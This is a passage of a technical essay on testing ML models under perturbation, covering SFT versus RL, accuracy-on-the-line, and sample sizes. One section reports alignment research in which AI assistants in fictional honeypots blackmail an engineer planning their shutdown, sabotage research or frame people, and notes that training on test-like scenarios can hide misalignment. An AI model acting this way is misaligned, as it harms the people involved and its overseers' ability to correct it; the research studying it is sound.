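The theorem is a weaker argument for collecting more data, because p is a share and more examples in the same proportions leave it unchanged. If K is 1,000, a method counts as common at a share of about 14.5 percent, and at most six methods can each have that much. The theorem therefore supports a better balance of methods, while larger datasets help mainly when a small one would miss some methods altogether. It also optimistically assumes that RL maximises the exact expected reward. In practice, RL learns from the solutions the model generates, and a rare method may never appear among them.

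### When fine-tuning stops

A comparison between SFT and RL also depends on when SFT stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, saved models throughout training and tested each version. In one task, a card game, the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the prompt in the altered test gave them the values 11, 12 and 13.

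As SFT continued, accuracy under the original rule kept rising, but accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then fell. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiments, gives figures for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5 percent during SFT, fell to 9.0 percent by the end of SFT, and rose to 15.4 percent after RL. Someone who compared only the last two versions would conclude that RL had given the model a new ability, although an earlier SFT version had done at least as well.

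The test had only 234 cases, so these percentages correspond to 41, 21 and 36 correct answers. The fall from 41 to 21 is larger than chance would usually produce, although the peak of 41 is probably partly luck, because it is the best result from many versions. The difference between 41 and 36 is too small to show that RL failed to reach the earlier peak.

Results on public benchmarks are similar in one respect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on written reasoning and then applied RL with mathematics problems:

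| Version of the model | Mathematics (average score) | Six other benchmarks (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the other benchmarks | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| After RL | 62.9 | 54.6 |

SFT and RL again end with nearly equal mathematics scores but different scores on other benchmarks. Here, however, the model scored best on those other benchmarks before any fine-tuning. These results are evidence that SFT damaged existing abilities, not that those abilities improved and then declined.

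RL did not always repair the damage. In the card game, RL helped the Llama model only if it began at an intermediate stage of SFT, when accuracy under the original rule was roughly 40 to 80 percent. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the balance of rewards, since RL has little to compare when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. RL raised a Qwen model's accuracy under the new rule from 14.1 to 19.7 percent when it started from the 800th saved version, but lowered it from 18.0 to 8.6 percent when it started from the 1,300th.

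RL without any SFT could be much more harmful. After 400 steps of RL on the original Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 52.0 to 53.1 percent, while its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 6.5. A developer who tracked only the mathematics score would have missed the drop in safety. This result comes from one model and one training recipe, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that RL generalises by nature.

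To look for the cause of the changes, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. Restoring the earlier directions changed the scores considerably, while restoring the earlier strengths had almost no effect. This resembles the linear examples, in which fragile and robust solutions differed in the directions of their weights, but it does not show which directions an evaluator should test.

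### Training on scenarios like the test

The same problem arises in alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model acting as a company's email assistant might learn that an engineer planned to shut it down, find evidence of his affair and use that evidence to blackmail him.

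*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used such dilemmas to compare ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. The test used "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model a tempting but unethical way to reach a goal. It averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three kinds, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers tried the most direct remedy first. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots similar to those in the test, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved correctly. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

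The researchers then generated the responses with added instructions, such as to be open and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still refused in every example, but it discussed its values and obligations instead of just continuing its task. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent. Some measurements gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

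Finally, they tried examples that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave on its own behalf. The table compares the datasets:

| Added training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Honeypots with plain refusals | About 30 | 15 |
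| Honeypots with ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3 |
| Larger set of honeypots with ethical reasoning | About 85 | About 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | About 1 |

The model trained on the advice set practically tied in the honeypot test with one trained on a honeypot set about 28 times as large. The advice-trained model did better on a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour, with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models compared.

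The content of the advice was essential. Claude wrote each response, then revised it to agree more closely with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, close to the 22 percent without added training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error. So training data that differ from the test are not automatically better, and part of the advice set's advantage may come from its more careful responses.

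### Why the honeypot test cannot rank the methods

A model that learns to refuse in honeypots may learn principles that also guide it elsewhere, or it may learn to recognise this kind of scenario and give the expected response. Both lead to a low rate of misbehaviour in new honeypots of the same kind, so the rate is poor evidence about which one the model learned.

Suppose a model trained on honeypots misbehaves in 1 percent of honeypots and 20 percent of unfamiliar dilemmas, while a model trained on advice misbehaves in 1 percent of honeypots and 5 percent of unfamiliar dilemmas. Testing both on a million more honeypots would confirm the tie but not reveal the difference in unfamiliar dilemmas. If the second model instead misbehaved in 2 percent of honeypots, a large enough honeypot test would rank the first model higher with high statistical confidence, even though it misbehaves four times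 as often in unfamiliar dilemmas.

The low score of 1 percent is better evidence of general good behaviour in the model trained on advice than in the model trained on honeypots. The test is close to nominal for the honeypot-trained model, because its cases resemble the training data. It is a stress test for the advice-trained model, which has to apply what it learned to decisions of its own. Kutasov and colleagues make the related point that training on cases like the test can make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

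They report the same problem in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiment but could not replace it.

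In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the text gave the AI a name other than Claude. A robust disposition not to sabotage research should not depend on the name. The researchers suspect that another name makes the model less likely to act as the character shaped by safety training, and more likely to continue the scenario as if it were a story about a dangerous AI.

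Researchers found that more varied training helped, even when the variety seemed irrelevant. In one RL experiment, they left the users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Misbehaviour in honeypot tests then declined faster during training. In another experiment, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

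Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the separate assessment for the comparison, and it covers only a finite set of failures. It can show that the honeypot score missed a difference, but not that the better model will behave well in every important situation.

### Identical examples and different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of artificial documents that explained why an assistant would prefer certain cheeses. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as choosing cream cheese over Brie.

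On unfamiliar subjects, the models followed the different explanations. The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. The researchers averaged their results over four training seeds. Questions about cheese could hardly have distinguished the models, because both had learned the same cheese preferences from the same conversations.

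This extra stage of training also reduced harmful actions by an AI email assistant. Before ordinary fine-tuning, the model was trained on documents about a specification, a statement of how it should behave and why. Averaged over four seeds, Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour rate fell from 54 to 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents.

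When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to up to 80,000 examples, both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero on that model. The methods may have become equally good, or a ceiling effect may hide a remaining difference. The researchers call for harder evaluations. This part of their experiment used only one seed.

### Success on every attempt

An average can also hide whether a model succeeds on the same tasks each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, on two benchmarks. They proposed twelve measures of reliability, including one for consistent outcomes:

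C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the agent's success rate in repeated attempts at task t. Two agents can both succeed in 80 percent of attempts but differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1. If an agent instead has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, its consistency approaches 0.36 as the number of attempts per task grows.

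Too few attempts make an agent look more consistent than it is. With one attempt per task, p̂ₜ can only be 0 or 1, so every agent gets a perfect consistency score. With five attempts, the second agent's score would still average about 0.49.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under perturbation by accuracy without it and capping the result at 1. They use separate scores for reworded instructions, changes in the format of data or tools, and faults such as a tool that stops responding. Like the drop in accuracy, this ratio can favour a weak agent. An agent that falls from 90 to 72 percent scores 0.8, while one that stays at 40 percent scores 1.

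Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved noticeably more than overall reliability, a measure that combined consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. The researchers who measured this treat reliability as separate from capability, although others argue that robustness largely follows from task performance.

Rabanser and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, data and training, so their results do not show whether a training method made an agent more or less reliable. Testing this would require an experiment that starts from the same model and changes only the training.

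## When the nominal score does predict perturbed performance

Among image classifiers that differ widely in quality, the nominal score usually predicts accuracy on altered data very well. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One test set was ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. All 78 classifiers trained without special measures for robustness were less accurate on the new photographs, but their accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

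### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and other kinds of image. They plotted each model's accuracy on altered data against its nominal accuracy and fitted a straight line. The line fits better if each accuracy is first converted to a probit, the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2.

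The table gives R², the share of the variation in altered accuracy that the line accounts for. (Apart from the fog and brightness tests, these are shifts in the data and not strictly perturbations.)

| Training images | Altered test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs of the same ten classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
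| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On the new CIFAR-10 photographs, old methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same line as modern networks. Changing the model size, the length of training or the amount of training data moves a model along the line but not off it.

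Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each form a round cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. One cloud has its centre at μ and the other at −μ. For a linear classifier with weights w, the probit of the nominal accuracy is

z = wᵀμ / (σ‖w‖).

Suppose a shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. The new probit is

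z′ = (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) (wᵀΔ/‖w‖).

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is usually small when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weight vector. With 100,000 dimensions, wᵀΔ/‖w‖ is typically about 0.003. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7 percent nominal accuracy falls to about 92 percent, and one with 84.1 percent falls to about 76 percent.

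The proof assumes that the shift is unrelated to the weights and does not change the shape of the clouds. Adding equally strong noise in every direction breaks the second assumption for real photographs, which vary far more in some directions than in others. This noise does the most harm to classifiers with large weights in directions where the nominal data hardly vary, as with the weight on the unused input x2. When Miller and colleagues added it to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that varied in the same pattern as the images.

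### Effective robustness

Because a better nominal score usually brings a better score on altered data, Taori and colleagues measure robustness relative to the line. Write L(x) for the altered accuracy that the line predicts at nominal accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = altered accuracy of f − L(nominal accuracy of f).

If two models have the same accuracy on nominal data, the line predicts the same accuracy for both on the altered data. If their actual accuracies on the altered data differ, their effective robustness differs by the same amount, and at least one of them must lie off the line.

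Taori and colleagues found few models far from the line that predicts accuracy on naturally altered images from nominal accuracy. Most techniques meant to improve robustness helped little on these images. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, but even their advantage was small and unreliable. One was 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which increases changes to images gradually, larger classifiers lost less accuracy, but their higher nominal accuracy explained this advantage.

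A model above the line can still be a poor choice. In a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version, because their nominal accuracy was much lower.

### Consistent answers from language models

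*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models become robust on a task as they master it, so researchers may need to measure robustness less. The team tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. In the easiest, IMDB, models judge whether a film review is positive, and the hardest, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions. They presented each question in 24 ways that kept its meaning, for example by rewording it, adding random characters or changing the worked examples in the prompt.

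A model counts as robust on a question if it gives the same answer all 24 times, whether right or wrong. This measures consistency rather than perturbed performance. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy accounted for 92.4 percent of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, accuracy ranged from 95 to 97 percent across models, while the share of questions answered consistently ranged from 81 to 94 percent.

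The researchers compared these results with a random baseline and found that the real models were far more consistent. A model that answered correctly with probability p each time, independently of its other answers, would be right all 24 times with probability p²⁴. This is about 0.5 percent when p is 0.8, and between 33 and 54 percent for the models on IMDB.

However, the baseline is easy to beat because some questions are harder than others. Beating it shows that errors cluster on particular questions, as we would expect with almost any model.

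Comparisons between models with equal accuracy are more informative, and some support the argument. In ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43 percent, and their robustness scores were 56 and 57 percent. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78 percent of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56 percent, although their accuracies differed by one point. That difference in robustness is unlikely to be due to chance in which 100 questions were chosen.

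Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light changes to the prompt and no closed models. A model that has mastered a task isn't always robust, even to changes in the prompt. The Sokoban models solved over 90 percent of the usual puzzles but none when the moves were renamed.

### Why a strong correlation says little about a tie

The six language datasets range from easy to very hard, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers range from simple methods to modern networks. Correlations over such wide ranges mostly reflect large differences in nominal score, so they are much less informative about two models whose nominal scores are nearly equal.

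Suppose nominal scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and each extra nominal point brings one extra perturbed point on average. Individual models deviate from this line with a standard deviation of 3.29 points, which I will call the scatter. The correlation is then

10 / √(10² + 3.29²) = 0.95.

Now keep only models with similar nominal scores, so that the standard deviation falls to one twentieth, or 0.5 points. If the scatter stays the same, the correlation becomes

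0.5 / √(0.5² + 3.29²) = 0.15.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The line predicts perturbed scores as accurately as before, but the nominal scores are now too close together to separate the models. If two models have the same nominal score, the difference between their perturbed scores has a standard deviation of 3.29 × √2, or about 4.7 points.

The same calculation with Miller and colleagues' values of R² shows how much depends on the perturbation. The table treats those values as if they came from ordinary percentages instead of probits, and again assumes a slope of 1 and a nominal standard deviation of 10 points, so its last two columns are only illustrative:

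| Altered CIFAR-10 test | R², all models | Correlation after restriction | Standard deviation of the gap between tied models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Fog | 0.990 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Brightness | 0.940 | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| Equal noise in every direction | 0.44 | 0.04 | 16 |

Two models that tie on CIFAR-10 will probably be almost equally accurate on new photographs of the same kind, but may differ greatly under noise. Part of the scatter around the line can come from the limited size of the tests, in which case the true gaps between models are smaller than the measured ones. Range restriction also explains why the line can hold across models with a wide range of scores even though models with similar scores differ under perturbation. Examples are the ResNet-50 runs that tied on clean photographs but differed on pixelated ones, and the robot policies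 that tied until an instruction contained a distracting clause.

### Exceptions to the line

For some shifts, nominal accuracy does not usefully predict shifted accuracy, even across a wide range of models. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from another hospital. Models with 95 percent nominal accuracy scored between about 50 percent (chance) and 95 percent on the new hospital's images. The variation remained large after they averaged ten training runs of each model, so the random seed was not its only source.

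Models trained on different data can also lie on different lines. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compares BASIC, trained on 6.6 billion images paired with text, with SEER, trained on a billion images without text. Their ImageNet accuracies were 85.7 and 85.8 percent. On naturally altered images, BASIC kept 97 percent of its accuracy and SEER kept 68 percent. Training with text did not reliably help with artificial changes such as blur and noise. ImageNet is also not strictly a nominal test for models trained mainly on other images.

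Sometimes models with higher nominal scores do worse on altered data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They point out that researchers who select models by nominal score will miss the most robust ones in these cases.

Wrong labels in the training data are one possible cause of an inverse relation between nominal score and perturbed performance. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label. Without corrupted labels, the relation was positive. When they corrupted labels at random and trained until the classifiers had memorised every label, it became inverse. When they stopped training before that point, it stayed positive but was weaker.

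To memorise an image's wrong label, a classifier has to use irrelevant features that happen to identify that image. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image 10 above the boundary between classes and gives a weight of 1 to each of k irrelevant features. A shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If k is 16, the score falls by 8 on average and crosses the boundary about 31 percent of the time. If k is 100, it falls by 50 on average and nearly always crosses. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding more data with the same share of wrong labels raised nominal accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

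### Which benchmarks produce the line

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the linear relationships between standard and shifted accuracy to the choice of test data. It derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a misleading shortcut, and shows that the linear relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it examines still show the relationship, which suggests that the harmful shortcuts still work on their shifted data.

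Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. If X-rays from a second hospital also show tubes mainly in patients with collapsed lungs, the network will do well at both hospitals. A test will reveal the fault only if it includes patients whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated. The line is still useful to a developer whose model will encounter only the first kind of shift, where the shortcut still works, but it is poor evidence that the model has avoided shortcuts.

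Averaging can hide such faults even when the test data contain them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each altered test set for images on which models with higher nominal accuracy did worse. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between nominal and altered accuracy was 0.86. Across 55,000 of those X-rays selected by this search, it was −0.60. The relation between the two accuracies must have been positive on the remaining X-rays, and strong enough to outweigh the majority.

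A search for unfavourable images will tend to find some, so the researchers selected the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation using another. The correlation stayed positive for randomly selected images and fell close to zero for the most frequently misclassified ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6 percent of the test images. The method shows that an average can hide a negative correlation, but not how often a deployed model would encounter the selected cases.

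*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that algorithms for predicting a model's performance on altered data failed on subgroups with strong misleading correlations but worked much better on subgroups without them.

### Stronger versions of the same perturbation

A ranking that holds under a mild perturbation can fail when the same perturbation becomes slightly stronger. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of noise to handwritten digits. They trained models on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to improve generalisation. For each method, the table averages the three models, out of 20, that did best at level 4:

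| Network and training method | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. With ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling differ by 0.4 points at level 4 and by almost 22 at level 6. The size of the level 6 gap is uncertain because the scores of the three ordinarily trained models had a standard deviation of 14.6 points at that level.

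### Using the nominal score as a screen

A nominal score can rule out weak candidates if researchers have already used similar models to measure the line relating nominal to perturbed scores for the relevant perturbation. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that this kind of prediction requires the line to exist and its slope and position to be known. If the altered data have no labels, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers an indirect check based on how often pairs of models agree on nominal and altered data.

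The nominal lead must also be large compared with the scatter around the line. Let b be the slope, e the scatter in points and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If the deviations of the two models are independent and normal, and the tests are large enough to ignore sampling error, the nominally better model is also better under the perturbation with probability

Φ( b × nominal lead / (e√2) ).

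This probability reaches 95 percent when the slope b times the nominal lead is about 2.3 times the scatter. With a slope of 1 and a scatter of 3.29 points, that requires a lead of about 7.6 points. A one-point lead gives only 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for a tie.

A developer can use this threshold to drop candidates that are too far behind the leader, then test the rest under perturbation. The calculation does not apply if the candidates learned from different kinds of data or memorised many wrong labels, or if the perturbation breaks a shortcut or is stronger than the one used to measure the line. In those cases, even a large gap in nominal score is not a safe reason to drop a candidate.

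## How many trials it takes to see a difference

A developer testing the remaining candidates under perturbation has to decide how many trials to run in each condition. The number depends on the models' success rates, how large a difference is worth finding, and how much risk of missing it the developer will accept.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose two models have true success rates p₁ and p₂ in one condition, and each makes n independent trials. The result of a single trial has variance p(1 − p), so the measured difference between the two success rates has variance

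[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

The square root of this is the standard error. At the 5 percent level, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the evaluator repeated the test many times, the measured differences would form a bell curve around the true difference, and 80 percent of them would lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. So for 80 percent power, the true difference must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials per model:

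n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To distinguish success rates of 70 and 50 percent, an evaluator needs about 90 trials of each model. For 60 and 50 percent the number is about 380, and for 55 and 50 percent about 1,560. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. These numbers assume 80 percent power and a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level. Raising the power to 90 percent takes about a third more trials.

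The formula also gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. If the two success rates are equally far above and below 50 percent, 200 trials of each model can detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran that many for each perturbation at each severity. With 50 trials, the number Barreiros and colleagues ran on real robots, the smallest detectable difference is about 27 points, and with 20 trials it is about 40. These figures apply only to comparisons between two particular trained models, because running more trials doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

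A test with too few trials can also exaggerate the differences it finds. Suppose two models have true rates of 70 and 50 percent and each gets 20 trials. The measured difference usually has to reach about 30 points to be significant, so someone who publishes only significant results will usually report a gap of about 30 points or more when the real one is 20. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, point out that such results can even favor the wrong model. They estimate that only 46 percent of the comparisons behind published claims of improvement on standard language benchmarks had adequate statistical power.

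### The ceiling effect

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA each succeeded in 190 of 200 nominal trials, or 95 percent. The Wilson interval, a good confidence interval for such a score, contains every true success rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p. The standard error would be 2.0 points if the true rate were 91 percent and 1.15 points if it were 97.3 percent, and in both cases a score of 95 percent would be just within range. The interval therefore runs from about 91 to 97 percent, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 9 percent, a more than threefold range.

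To compare tests of different difficulty, we need a measure of the difference between models that makes sense at every success rate. Statisticians often use log-odds. A fixed number of percentage points doesn't work, because a model that succeeds 97 percent of the time cannot improve by 12 points. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and 97 percent has about 3.5. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

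The table shows how many trials it takes to distinguish two models that differ by 0.5 in log-odds:

| Weaker model (%) | Stronger model (%) | Difference (points) | Trials of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.2 | 12.2 | 250 |
| 80 | 86.8 | 6.8 | 460 |
| 90 | 93.7 | 3.7 | 860 |
| 95 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 1,670 |
| 97 | 98.2 | 1.2 | 2,750 |

Near the ceiling, each model's results vary less, which reduces the number of trials needed. But the difference between the models shrinks too, and the formula squares it. If δ is the difference in log-odds and the two success rates are close, the difference in success rates is about δp(1 − p), and the formula becomes

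n ≈ 15.7 / [δ² p(1 − p)].

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 percent and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 100 percent, so very low success rates cause the same problem. If the weaker model succeeds 3 percent of the time, the evaluator needs about 1,720 trials of each model.

In the last row of the table, 2,750 trials produce only about 80 failures from the weaker model and 50 from the stronger one. Both models succeed on nearly all the other trials, so those trials help little in telling them apart.

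The table assumes that the log-odds difference stays at 0.5 as the test gets harder. If the models instead differed by 3 points at every level, the difference would be easier to detect near the ceiling. Distinguishing 98 from 95 percent takes about 580 trials of each model, while distinguishing 53 from 50 percent takes about 4,350. Neither assumption need hold, and a perturbation can also create a difference that was absent from the nominal test, as the distracting clause did between the two tied robot policies. The severity of the perturbation determines how far the scores are from the ceiling.

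By 2020, the best models scored so high on some language benchmarks that there was little room left to show improvement. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, the best model was right on 97.2 percent of 1,821 sentences. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to be about 1 point better to have an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. The improvements claimed in the papers they surveyed averaged 0.57 points.

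### Testing both models on the same cases

Some cases are harder than others for every model, so one model may score higher just because it got easier cases. Paired evaluation, which tests both models on the same cases, removes this source of error and often reduces the number of trials needed.

When two models attempt the same cases, there are four possible outcomes for each case. Both succeed, both fail, only A succeeds or only B succeeds. Cases with the same outcome for both models don't affect the difference between their scores. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of cases where only A succeeds and c is the number where only B does, it calculates

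z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The result is significant at the 5 percent level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

A medical example shows how much pairing can matter. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, reanalysed a study of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Before an additional course of treatment, 65 had a complete response, and afterwards 75 did. If the two counts had come from separate groups, the P value would be about 0.26. But they came from the same patients, and only 22 changed, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. McNemar's test gives z = 2.13 and P = 0.033.

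The test comes in several versions, and the choice of version can determine whether a result is significant. The "exact" version gives P = 0.053 for the same patients. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the rate of false alarms in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, and the exact version's rate averaged only 2 percent instead of the intended 5. That version is so strict that it often misses real differences. The researchers recommend the mid-P version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact P value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios, and it gives P = 0.035 for the patients. The simple formula above is also acceptable if the evaluator can tolerate a rate slightly over 5 percent.

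To find the number of pairs needed, give each case a score of 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of cases on which the models disagree and Δ the difference between their success rates. The average score is Δ and its variance is d − Δ². Since Δ² is usually small, the number of pairs for 80 percent power is

n ≈ 7.84 × d / Δ².

An evaluator needs about 630 pairs to detect a difference of 5 points if the models disagree on 20 percent of cases, and about 1,570 if they disagree on half. Two models that each succeed about half the time would disagree on half the cases if their results were unrelated, so 1,570 pairs is almost the same as the 1,560 trials of each model that an unpaired test needs. Pairing saves trials only to the extent that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same cases.

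The same reasoning applies to scores between 0 and 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, shows that pairing lowers the variance of the measured difference by 2C/n, where C is the covariance between the two models' expected scores on a question. In its example, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing lowers the variance by a third. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 969 questions with pairing and about 1,450 without it.

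An evaluator has to estimate d before the test. For models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how often models agreed on a set of practice questions and how often they agreed on the test questions. But both sets came from the same distribution, and perturbing the questions can greatly change the share of disagreements.

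Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, measured this for one robot policy, GR00T N1.5. In simulation, it attempted four household tasks from 20 starting arrangements each, first without a perturbation and then in 12 perturbed conditions. Each perturbed attempt used the same arrangement and random seed as its unperturbed partner. These are the results for four of the conditions:

| Condition | Success became failure | Failure became success | Outcomes changed, of 80 | Drop (points) |
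|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera slightly rotated | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot slightly displaced | 14 | 8 | 22 | 7.5 |
| Camera moderately rotated | 21 | 6 | 27 | 18.8 |
| Strongest blur | 59 | 0 | 59 | 73.8 |

The slight rotation left the average the same but changed the outcome in a tenth of the cases. For the displaced robot, McNemar's test gives P = 0.2, so 80 pairs were too few to establish a drop of 7.5 points. If the true drop and share of changed outcomes match those observed, detecting the drop reliably would take about 380 pairs, or about 580 attempts in each condition without pairing. These comparisons are within one model, but the same calculation applies to two models that attempt the same perturbed cases.

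### Completion times

Scoring a trial only as success or failure discards most of what the evaluator saw. Two robots may both place an object in its bin, one in five seconds and the other in fifty. The *PhAIL* benchmark, published in May 2026, uses completion times to compare policies with fewer trials. Its sole author, Sergey Arkhangelskiy, works at Positronic Robotics, whose open-source software runs the benchmark. He therefore has an interest in its adoption, although none of the four policies he tested is the company's.

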